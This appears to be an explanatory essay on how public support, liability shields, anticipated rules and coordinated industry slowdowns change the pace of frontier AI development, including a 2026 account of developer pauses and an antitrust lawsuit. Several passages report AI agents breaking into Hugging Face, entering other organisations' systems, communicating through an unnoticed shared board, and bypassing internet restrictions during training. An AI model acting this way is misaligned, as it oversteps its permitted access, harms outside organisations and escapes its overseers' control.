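Researchers cannot tell from the spending figures how much sooner a model arrived because of public support. The Texas pause offers a better test, because they could compare data centres there with similar projects in other states, but they would still have to find out whether any delay to a data centre also delayed a model.

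Even a large change in a developer's resources may shift its timetable by only a few months. In Gan's model, a developer takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it cuts the share of its computing that it uses for capability research from 50% to 25%, this takes only 22.1 months, because its total computing keeps growing. A government that paid a developer to make this cut would therefore delay it by about four months. Gan also finds that when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down by a smaller amount, so paying a single company achieves much less than a rule for all of them.

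### Protection from lawsuits and rules

A liability shield protects a company from some claims for the harm it causes. A regulatory waiver excuses it from a rule, and preemption of state laws would excuse a whole industry from those laws. These benefits are tempting because they cost the government almost nothing at first, but people harmed by a model may bear the losses later.

The main objection to a liability shield is that it gives developers less reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would do 1,000 units of harm to outsiders, and an extra month of testing costs 6 units and lowers the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. A developer that must pay for all the harm will test, because testing saves it 10 units on average. If a law caps its liability at 400, testing would save it only 4, so it skips the testing and releases the model a month earlier.

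The cap makes no difference if the company's assets are worth only 400, since it couldn't pay more than that. A shield therefore reduces a company's care most for accidents that are serious but that it could afford to pay for. Even without a shield, liability may be too weak for the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition leads frontier developers to invest in preventing many ordinary accidents, because a reliable product sells better, but that they neglect research on catastrophic risks. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, private liability does raise the cost of unsafe deployment, because it falls on the company that deploys, while the harm from a catastrophe is shared.

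Liability also works only if victims can find out who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Removing the right to sue over such harms would therefore change developers' behaviour less than removing the right to sue over visible accidents.

Supporters of liability shields reply that unpredictable lawsuits can punish careful companies too. Suppose proper testing costs 10, but courts disagree about what counts as proper, so a developer expects to pay 30 in damages if it doesn't test and 25 if it does. Testing costs more than the 5 it saves. A safe harbour, which protects any company that meets a published standard, would reduce the 25 to nothing. Testing would then save 30, which is more than it costs.

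This reply supports conditional shields, not general immunity. For example, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their models, but only if they publish technical documentation. But any safe harbour gives a company no legal reason to do more than the standard requires. If the standard requires only documents, a developer can qualify without delaying anything.

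Vaccines offer some support for the argument about certainty. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several American manufacturers out of the market for childhood vaccines. In 1986 Congress restricted such lawsuits and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. This made manufacturers' costs predictable. But vaccine makers need the government's approval before they can sell a product. American AI developers don't, so shielding them from lawsuits would remove one of the few legal checks on an early release.

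## What developers do between an announcement and its enforcement

Months or years usually pass between the day a government announces a rule and the day it can punish a company for breaking it. An anticipation effect is a change in behaviour during this period, or even before the announcement if people expect the rule. A developer can respond in five main ways:

- wait to invest or launch until the rule is clear;
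- rush to launch before the rule applies;
- withhold a product from the region that has the rule;
- stockpile inputs, such as chips, that it may not be able to buy later;
- move work to a place without the rule.

When a government announces a rule before enforcing it, developers may wait, which slows development, or rush to launch, which speeds it up. The announcement may therefore have the opposite effect from the one the government wanted. Which they do depends mostly on how much rivals would gain while they waited and on whether products launched early are exempt from the rule.

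### Waiting until the rule is clear

Suppose a developer can launch a model now or in a year, when it will know whether the government has chosen a lenient rule or a strict one. The launch costs 100. The model will earn 150 under the lenient rule and 70 under the strict one, and the developer considers the two equally likely. If it launches now, it gains 50 or loses 30, for an average gain of 10. If it waits, it launches only under the lenient rule, for an average gain of 25, which is worth 22.7 today at a discount rate of 10% a year. The developer therefore waits, even though launching now would be profitable on average. Economists call the extra 12.7 an option value, and it comes from avoiding the loss of 30.

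Competition can reverse the decision to wait. If a rival would take 60% of the value of waiting, that value falls to 9.1, and launching now is better. The developer then waits only if the chance of the strict rule is above 51%, compared with 13% without the rival.

The rival may want to wait too. Suppose each developer gets 22.7 if both wait, but 13.6 less if only the other launches now. If customers gain that 13.6 through lower prices, launching alone is worth 10, so each developer waits if it sees more than a 7% chance that the other will. If the first to launch captures the whole 13.6, launching alone is worth 23.6, so both launch now and get 10 each.

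Competition can cancel the slowing effect of uncertainty about future rules. It can even make that uncertainty speed developers up, if a strict rule would make it harder for latecomers to enter the market. A developer that had planned another year of testing may then launch immediately, because it could otherwise lose its place to a rival that entered before the rule.

Waiting is also less attractive when a developer can undo its decision. In the example without a rival, launching now would be worth 23, slightly more than waiting, if the developer could withdraw the model under the strict rule and lose only 4 instead of 30. Uncertain rules should therefore delay data centres and training runs, whose costs a developer can't recover, more than the release of a finished model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on the day it received the government's order, though a withdrawal can damage customers'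 trust.

Power plants are a good test of this argument because investors can't move them once they're built. Many American states passed laws that required utilities to get a minimum share of their electricity from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, compared how much companies invested in response across these states. Some of the states had earlier passed laws to restructure their electricity markets and then repealed them, so investors there had more reason to fear that the renewable requirement wouldn't last either.

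Companies invested less in new plants in those states. *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gave preliminary averages. After a renewable requirement took effect, annual investment rose from 28 to 204 megawatts in states without a repeal, but only from 45 to 108 in states with one.

The same presentation found that a past repeal reduced investment that served the state's own requirement, but not investment that served demand from the wider region. This makes it less likely that companies invested less in states that repeal reforms simply because those states are worse places to build. However, only eight states had repealed restructuring, and the comparison can't distinguish companies that waited from companies that built elsewhere.

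A company may also wait to let a rival deal with the regulator first. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the American approval process than later ones. By the study's rough estimate, the delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and fell when the regulator published objective guidelines. The pioneer's delay therefore seems to come from the regulator's uncertainty about what to ask for.

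The study measured actual approval times, but American AI developers don't need such approval. The closest parallel in AI is a government review whose standards officials are still working out, as in June 2026. A developer that lets a rival go first can learn from the rival's experience, but in a close race it may lose more than seven months' worth of advantage.

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) tested how companies that use AI respond to news of regulation. It surveyed more than a thousand American managers and showed them different proposed AI regulations, chosen at random. Information about regulation reduced AI adoption in small firms and made managers rate safety and transparency as more important. Managers in healthcare and pharmaceuticals intended to file more patents, while those in retail intended to file fewer.

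Managers were randomly assigned the proposals they saw, so differences between firms can't easily explain the results. But the survey measured stated intentions, and managers who have just read about a safety rule may say that safety matters without changing any plans. Most of them also decide whether to use AI, not when to release a frontier model. Developers lose some revenue if their customers adopt less AI, but we can't infer from this whether developers would wait.

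### Rushing to beat the rule

Launching early is most attractive when a rule has a grandfathering clause, which gives products already on the market lighter or later requirements than new ones. In the example above, suppose any model on sale before the rule could keep earning 150, even if the rule were strict. Launching now would be worth 50 instead of 10, so the developer would launch at once, with or without a rival.

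Uncertainty about a policy can hasten investment when investing early protects against a change, and delay it when it doesn't. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models investors who can sign a contract that guarantees a price for renewable electricity. When they expect a cut in that price to be more likely or larger, they are willing to invest under worse market conditions, because a signed contract protects them from the cut. In the states Fabrizio studied, a repeal could also hurt investors who had already built.

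Companies rushed to install wind power in the United States in 2012, when a federal tax credit was due to expire. They installed about 13 gigawatts that year and only about one gigawatt in 2013. Without the deadline, companies would probably have built many of these projects a few months later, so anyone who looked only at 2012 would greatly overestimate the credit's effect.

Landowners can also rush to keep a rule from ever applying to them. The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging where a protected animal lives, but not on similar land that the animal hasn't reached yet. The red-cockaded woodpecker needs mature pines, so a landowner who cuts them before any birds arrive can legally avoid the restrictions. A single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber.

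Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina surveyed in 1984 and again in 1990. They used the number of woodpecker colonies near each plot to measure the risk of restrictions, and controlled for the age, value and type of the trees. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being felled during those six years if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if it was in an area with many colonies.

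Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees up to 3.3 years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if 10% of owners cut their trees at age 40 instead of 70. In the Sandhills, the region with the most birds, they estimate that the extra felling removed habitat that could have supported 21 to 67 colonies under ideal conditions. Private land there had 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

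The study measures actual felling, and no other protected species in the region complicated the comparison, which makes other explanations less likely. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that landowners near the woodpeckers were more likely to cut. But the estimate for colonies within five miles was not statistically significant, perhaps because the law had already stopped some of those owners from felling. The study also doesn't show how much habitat the law saved on land that already had birds, so the law may still have helped the species overall.

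The rush seems to have faded when the rules became less strict. From 1992 the government reduced the area that landowners had to protect. In 1995 it began promising landowners who looked after their existing birds that it would not impose further restrictions when more arrived. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early felling in data from the 1990s. Other things also changed in that decade, but the result fits the theory, since owners had less to gain from felling early.

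A delay between proposing a rule and applying it can be enough to make people rush to do what the rule would restrict. In 1999 North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands. Within a few months, landowners had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they normally did in a year, according to the press account that Lueck and Michael cite.

### The green paradox

A future limit on a product can increase its sales today. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that if owners of coal or oil expect climate policy to reduce future demand, they will sell more now, which lowers the price and raises emissions before the policy begins. He called this the green paradox.

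In November 1990 the United States adopted a law against acid rain that would cap sulphur dioxide emissions from the dirtiest coal-fired power plants from January 1995. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, derived three predictions for the years in between: coal would become cheaper, the plants would burn more of it, and they would switch to coal with more sulphur, whose owners had the most to lose from the cap. They tested the last two by comparing the affected plants with others that already had to obey federal limits and so had less freedom to pollute more.

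Only the first prediction clearly came true. The economists report in their VoxEU summary that the price of coal fell by about 9% after the announcement, and that the price gap between high- and low-sulphur coal widened by 40%. But the affected plants as a group did not burn more coal. Only those that bought much of it on the open market, instead of under long contracts, did so. The sulphur content of the coal fell, especially in states where regulators had to approve a plant's compliance plan in advance.

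The fall in price is less certain evidence than the comparison between plants, because railways were cutting the cost of transporting coal in the same period. The plants also couldn't rush much, because many had contracts lasting about ten years, they already ran close to full capacity, and cheaper coal didn't make people use much more electricity. AI developers face similar limits. A company can release a nearly finished model a month early, but not one it hasn't trained, and it may not be able to get more chips.

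Even a law that never passes can have an anticipation effect. In 2010 the US Senate was working on a bill to put a price on carbon emissions starting in 2013. In April Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew his support just before he and his colleagues were due to present it. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, found that the price of coal for future delivery then rose by more than market conditions would explain, so the bill's expected passage must have been holding the price down. He estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, or about 0.2% of annual US emissions, apparently because buyers stored more coal. Because the bill failed, no later reduction made up for these extra emissions.

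Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding that week, so the bill may not have been the only cause of the price change. It is also unclear when traders heard the news. In a betting market on whether a climate bill would pass, the chance of passage fell five percentage points on each day of that weekend, then recovered almost five on Monday.

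Norman and Schlenker therefore compared daily changes in this betting market with oil prices over about a year and a half. When the bill looked more likely to pass, oil for future delivery became cheaper. They estimate that the debate over the bill increased oil consumption by one to three days' worth of global use. This effect was small, and they inferred it from prices rather than observing the extra consumption.

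The comparison with AI is imperfect because coal burned today isn't available tomorrow, whereas a developer can sell a model for as long as customers want it. But models lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a developer that expects to have to stop or slow down in two years has a similar reason to earn as much as it can beforehand. If it expects a limit on the largest training runs, it might start such a run early. A failed bill could then speed up AI development, just as the failed carbon bill seems to have raised emissions.

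### The AI Act's deadline for existing models

The EU's AI Act gave developers a reason to release models sooner. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the European market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the extra time mattered to developers, we would expect more releases than usual just before the 2025 date and fewer just after it. Suppose companies normally release ten models a month. If they released 15 in July and five in August, that would suggest they had brought five forward. If they released 15 and then ten, it would look more like July was simply a busy month.

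The best-known releases don't suggest a rush to beat the deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Either company could probably have gained the extra two years by releasing its model less than a week earlier. xAI did release Grok 4 in July, but nothing about the timing links it to the deadline. These few dates can't rule out a rush among smaller developers, and they don't show when the companies had originally planned to launch.

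The deadline was likely to have little effect on frontier developers. The Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so the exemption protected a model from penalties for only one year. By then its developer would usually have replaced it with a newer model that had to comply anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily accepted many of the duties by signing the EU's code of practice.

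Grandfathering can also encourage companies to keep old products in use. Di Maria and colleagues recall that when the United States set stricter standards for new coal plants in the 1970s, owners ran their old plants longer, and pollution fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped. A developer could similarly keep improving an exempt model instead of replacing it. The Commission's guidelines treat further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle if it builds on the same large pre-training run. This makes it hard to say exactly when an old model becomes a new one.

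The incentive to rush is stronger for the AI Act's high-risk systems. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when those duties begin, unless the company later makes significant changes to their design. For a hiring program sold for ten years with few changes, this exemption could be worth far more than a two-year one is for a frontier model. By postponing the high-risk duties, the EU also gave companies an extra 12 or 16 months to bring products to market under the exemption. Any rush before the new dates would mostly affect software built on frontier models, not the training of the models.

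### Withholding products from Europe

A developer that operates worldwide doesn't have to delay a product everywhere because of one region's rules. Say a model would earn $10 million a month, $2 million of it in the EU, and the legal work for the EU launch takes four months. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost $40 million. Delaying it only in the EU would cost $8 million and leave the launch date elsewhere unchanged.

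Apple and Meta have both held back AI products from the EU. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would not offer its new AI features, Apple Intelligence, there that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large technology companies to make their products work with those of rivals, and argued that complying could compromise users' privacy and security. The features reached iPhone owners in the US in October 2024 and those in the EU about five months later.

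Translation could explain part of this delay, because the update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish. But EU customers had been able to use Apple Intelligence in English on Mac computers since October, and the competition law's special duties covered Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software. Since the company, the features and the customers were largely the same, this difference suggests that the law, or Apple's response to it, caused at least some of the delay. The law may not have made a delay necessary, though, because Apple was in dispute with the Commission and may have wanted Europeans to notice what they were missing because of the law.

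Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. The assistant arrived in March 2025 with fewer features than in the United States. In July 2024, Meta decided to withhold its upcoming models that could process images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. The licences for the image-processing versions of Llama 3.2, and later for Llama 4, barred EU-based companies from using the models directly.

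All of these cases show whether products were actually available, which is stronger evidence than a survey. But they mainly concern privacy and competition laws that already applied, so they are better evidence about uncertainty over existing law than about fear of a future AI rule. Companies also choose how to explain a delay, and "regulatory uncertainty" could reflect a real legal obstacle, a shortage of staff for the European launch, or an attempt to influence the regulator. The European delays are good evidence that rules affect where people can use AI. They are weak evidence that rules slow the development of the most advanced models, because Meta still trained and released its models elsewhere.

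### Buying chips before a ban

Developers that expect to lose access to an input can buy it early. Suppose a Chinese developer will need a chip next year. Buying it now adds 25% to its cost, because the purchase ties up money and the chip will be closer to obsolete by then. If the United States bans the chip, the developer will have to pay double on the black market. Buying early is worthwhile if the chance of a ban is above 25%.

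In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the A800, that it could still sell there. In August 2023 the press reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, with about $1 billion due for delivery that year. That October the United States banned the A800 too. Most of the order was due in 2024, so the companies could get those chips only if Nvidia delivered them before the ban.

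Something similar happened with the next weaker chip, the H20. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, and in April the US government began to require a licence to export it. Nvidia reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Orders overstate a stockpile because they include chips that the seller has not delivered.

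Besides fear of a ban, growing demand for chips could explain some of these purchases. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a very popular model in January 2025, and many Chinese companies wanted chips to run it. Demand was also growing elsewhere, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was 73% higher in that quarter than a year earlier. To isolate the effect of the expected ban, researchers would have to compare H20 sales with sales of similar chips to countries that expected no ban.

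Companies can also end up with a useful stockpile of chips by accident. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the 2022 ban. It used AI for trading and started building this cluster in 2021, so it may not have been trying to avoid a ban.

Unlike coal, chips can be used without being consumed, so a developer that stockpiles them early can also start training on them early. A warning of export controls may therefore speed up Chinese developers at first and slow them down only later, when their rivals have newer chips than they do.

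Researchers can study how investors respond to such controls with an event study, which compares a company's share return on the day of some news with the return expected from the whole market's movement. On 16 April 2025, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed the H20 licence requirement, its shares fell 6.9% and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. If Nvidia's shares usually move one and a half times as much as the index, the market accounts for about 4.7 percentage points of the fall, leaving about 2.2 for the news. This estimate is rough because Nvidia makes up a large part of the index and investors were also worried about tariffs that day.

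Event studies also miss any effect that investors had already priced in. If investors had given the licence requirement a 50% chance, half of its effect would already have been in the share price, and the remaining 2.2% would imply a total effect of about 4.4%. Lemoine (2013), an early draft of the coal study, uses Graham's withdrawal partly because the news came from private negotiations and so was less likely to be priced in.

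*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) builds daily measures of news about four kinds of AI risk and tests whether shares that respond strongly to that news earn different returns. The results differ clearly between the four kinds. Peaks in coverage came mainly from policy events, including the AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and companies' voluntary safety commitments.

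This could indicate that investors care about AI policy, but the study measures their response to a mixture of news over time, not to a single announcement. Share prices also don't show how fast a company will develop AI. A rule that delays a developer by three months could raise its share price if it delays rivals by six, and a tax could lower the price without changing any release date.

### Moving work elsewhere

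Whether a developer can avoid a rule by relocating depends on what the rule applies to. The AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so a developer that moves its office out of Paris must still comply if it wants French customers. A single state's pause on new data centres, like the one in Texas, is much easier to avoid by building elsewhere. Threatening to leave can also weaken a rule before it passes, and it costs much less than leaving.

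American export controls have given Chinese developers a reason to train models abroad. In November 2025 the press reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were using data centres in South-East Asia to train models on Nvidia chips that they couldn't buy for use in China. These reports are evidence of what developers actually do, though both companies also have many customers in the region and would want some computing power there anyway.

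Price changes can shift activity from one country to another even if no company moves. According to VoxEU's account of the acid rain study, climate policy carries this risk because when rich countries burn less coal and oil, world prices fall and other countries burn more. The economists consider this "leakage" a greater danger than the green paradox, because developing countries often have fewer local rules to limit the increase.

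AI chips could leak abroad in the same way. Suppose a strict rule leads developers in one country to buy 20% fewer chips. If chip factories are running at full capacity, they will keep making the same number, and the price will fall until someone else buys the rest. If the factories cut production instead, less computing power will move abroad. Even if all of it moves, frontier development may slow temporarily, because the new buyers could need months or years to catch up with the developers that held back.

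## Slowing down together: binding rules for all and antitrust law

If a rule binds only some developers, the others can overtake them. Several developers therefore say they would slow down if all developers had to. In the terms of the two-developer example, they claim to be in an assurance game. If they are right, a government could slow the race by convincing each developer that its rivals will slow down too.

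### What a government would have to supply

A slowdown has to cover every serious rival. If a competitor outside the rule is six months behind the leading developers, a three-month pause lets it close half the gap, and a six-month pause lets it catch up. The leaders can therefore pause for no longer than their lead over the best developer outside the rule. A report summarised by Fudan University proposes a pause only if well-funded laboratories in several countries stop together.

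Developers also need to know whether their rivals are complying. Suppose there are five developers, and each thinks that any one rival is 90% likely to comply. The chance that all four rivals comply is then only 66%. In the earlier example, with an expected penalty of 2.5, a developer held back only if it was more than 75% sure its rival would comply. If one fast rival among four does as much damage as the single rival in that example, 66% is too low. Inspections that raised confidence in each rival to 98% would raise the chance that all four comply to 92%, which is enough.

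Inspecting AI developers is difficult because they don't always know what is happening in their own systems. The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, recounts that for months, models OpenAI was training had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company discovered this only after its models had hacked Hugging Face.

The expected penalty must also exceed what a developer gains by cheating. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. Suppose a company of that size could gain $3 billion by secretly breaking a slowdown. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $2 billion, so the company would cheat even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 10% would be $6.7 billion and would deter it if the chance of paying were above 45%. A government that can block the model can take away most of the gain, but not what the developer has already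 learned from using the model internally.

Finally, if the government leaves developers to settle the details among themselves, they need legal permission, because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems in misconfigured tests. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

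Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers also published an open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

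On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
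2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that this step lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down, and that the steps that would slow it depend on other people.

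Amodei's main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" after an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, according to *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026).

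Eight days later, one of OpenAI's agents got around internet restrictions during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue, which makes up for some of the lost time.

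In the first essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it allowed "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. By that measure, this six-week delay is small, at about 12% of one year and 6% of two.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. He proposes five elements for a federal law, which UA.News describes in detail:

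1. Developers assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test and audit models, and a regulator can stop a dangerous release.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve later ones. The regulator can extend this period.
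5. Developers may not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a limit on computing power.

In OpenAI's statement a few hours later, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. The limit would rise as safety methods improve. Before moving to the next level, a company would have to show that it had safeguards against that level's risks, starting with people's ability to monitor and understand the model. OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company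 that broke the rules.

Some critics found Amodei's plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### How much a waiting period slows development

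Since November, Anthropic has applied a 14-day version of the fourth rule to itself. During the wait, researchers can still use the previous model. If research with the old model is *a* times as fast as with the new one, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − *a*) days.

If the old model is three quarters as useful as the new one, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 3.5 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 22.5. But if new models become so good at research that the old one is only a quarter as useful, the same waits delay the next model by 10.5 and 67.5 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding up its own development most. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

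The formula assumes that the developer sets the new model aside. But Anthropic exempts research on safety and security, and some of that work also makes models more capable.

### How much of the restraint came from governments

No government is known to have ordered any of these pauses. The summer pauses followed security incidents, so a threat of law isn't needed to explain them. Anthropic had also delayed a model well before the US government restricted any company's AI model. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was.

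President Trump was also pushing against a slowdown. After the September essay, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A developer that wanted only to please the White House would not have announced that it was slowing down.

Fear of Congress is a more plausible influence. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The midterm elections were then 51 days away, and legislators were asking to stay in session to act on AI. The Democrats went on to win both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to regulate when they take over in January. The election result can't have caused Anthropic's training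 delay, because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, but it may have affected when Amodei published his proposals.

Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days but asks for a law that would make everyone wait four to six times as long. This difference may be better evidence about the race, since it is how a company should behave in an assurance game, where each company is willing to slow down if the others do. But a company gives up little by asking for a law that may never pass, so it could also do this for good publicity.

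### Why an agreed slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically treat agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output as illegal, but they weigh the benefits and harms of many other agreements. An agreement to slow the improvement of AI models resembles a limit on output, since customers would pay the same price for a product that gets better more slowly.

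Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made this argument in a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September. They accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down, mainly through their public statements on 12 September, and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They cite the July letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown reduced the value of ten million people's subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year, those subscribers would lose $240 million and the companies could owe $720 million.

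According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to companies asking the government for regulation. They also do not object if a company slows down by itself. In the assurance game, though, acting individually fails, because a developer that isn't sure its rivals will slow down goes fast.

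The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Companies may legally do the same thing if each decides for itself, and the statements of 12 September contained no shared schedule. Hassabis explicitly left the details open. But rivals don't need a signed contract to break the law. A court could infer an agreement from a public proposal followed by public acceptances, especially if the companies then slowed down in similar ways.

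AI developers that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law even if their motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, which the association had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would have a better case if they could show that their agreement made customers' products more reliable, since that is a benefit to competition.

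### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei anticipated the problem, writing that the government would not have to join the developers' discussions but would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start work.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Each company can admit evaluators or publish its test results on its own, and competitors can generally lobby for a law together. They can also help write technical standards, as long as they don't use them to shut out rivals. None of this requires an antitrust exemption. An agreement to delay training by three months, or to keep capabilities below a shared limit, is much riskier legally. Amodei asked the government to support only "some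 forms of coordination" that would affect pace.

Informal approval from officials would offer developers little protection from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, ruling that officials' knowledge or tacit approval could not make the scheme legal. The ruling matters for the White House Accord because its signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards. They can probably discuss how to audit models safely, but discussing when to release them may put them at legal risk.

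Even a formal waiver from an antitrust agency would only be a promise not to sue. Customers could still sue, and a later administration could withdraw the waiver. The Federal Trade Commission may also be reluctant to help, given its chairman's warning about safety rules that protect established companies. Congress could give firmer protection by passing an exemption that specifies which subjects it covers and when it expires.

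### A private pact, a supervised pact and a statute

In September, the legislators behind the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois urged developers to make a pact immediately. Developers would negotiate this "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" together, and third parties would verify it. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, presents the pact as a supplement to legislation, meant to slow the race while governments catch up.

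The main alternatives are a pact that the government supervises and a law:

| | Private pact | Supervised pact | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that join | Developers that join, perhaps under pressure from officials | Every developer the law defines |
| Who checks | Evaluators the members accept | Officials or evaluators they approve | A regulator or licensed auditors |
| Cost of cheating | Other members start racing again | The same, plus the loss of official favour or contracts | Fines or a blocked model |
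| Antitrust risk | High if it limits pace | High unless a law authorises it | Low for doing what the law requires |
| Time to set up | Weeks or months | Months | Often years |

A private pact depends on members finding out quickly when someone cheats. In the two-developer example, a developer that secretly goes fast gains 2 per round while its rival holds back. Once the rival finds out and also goes fast, the cheater loses 2 per round, getting 4 instead of 6. Suppose rounds last three months and the developers expect the race to last about a year, or four rounds. If the rival finds out after one round, the cheater gains 2 and then loses 6 over the other three, so it would have done better to comply. If discovery takes three rounds, it gains 6 and loses only 2, so it does better by cheating.

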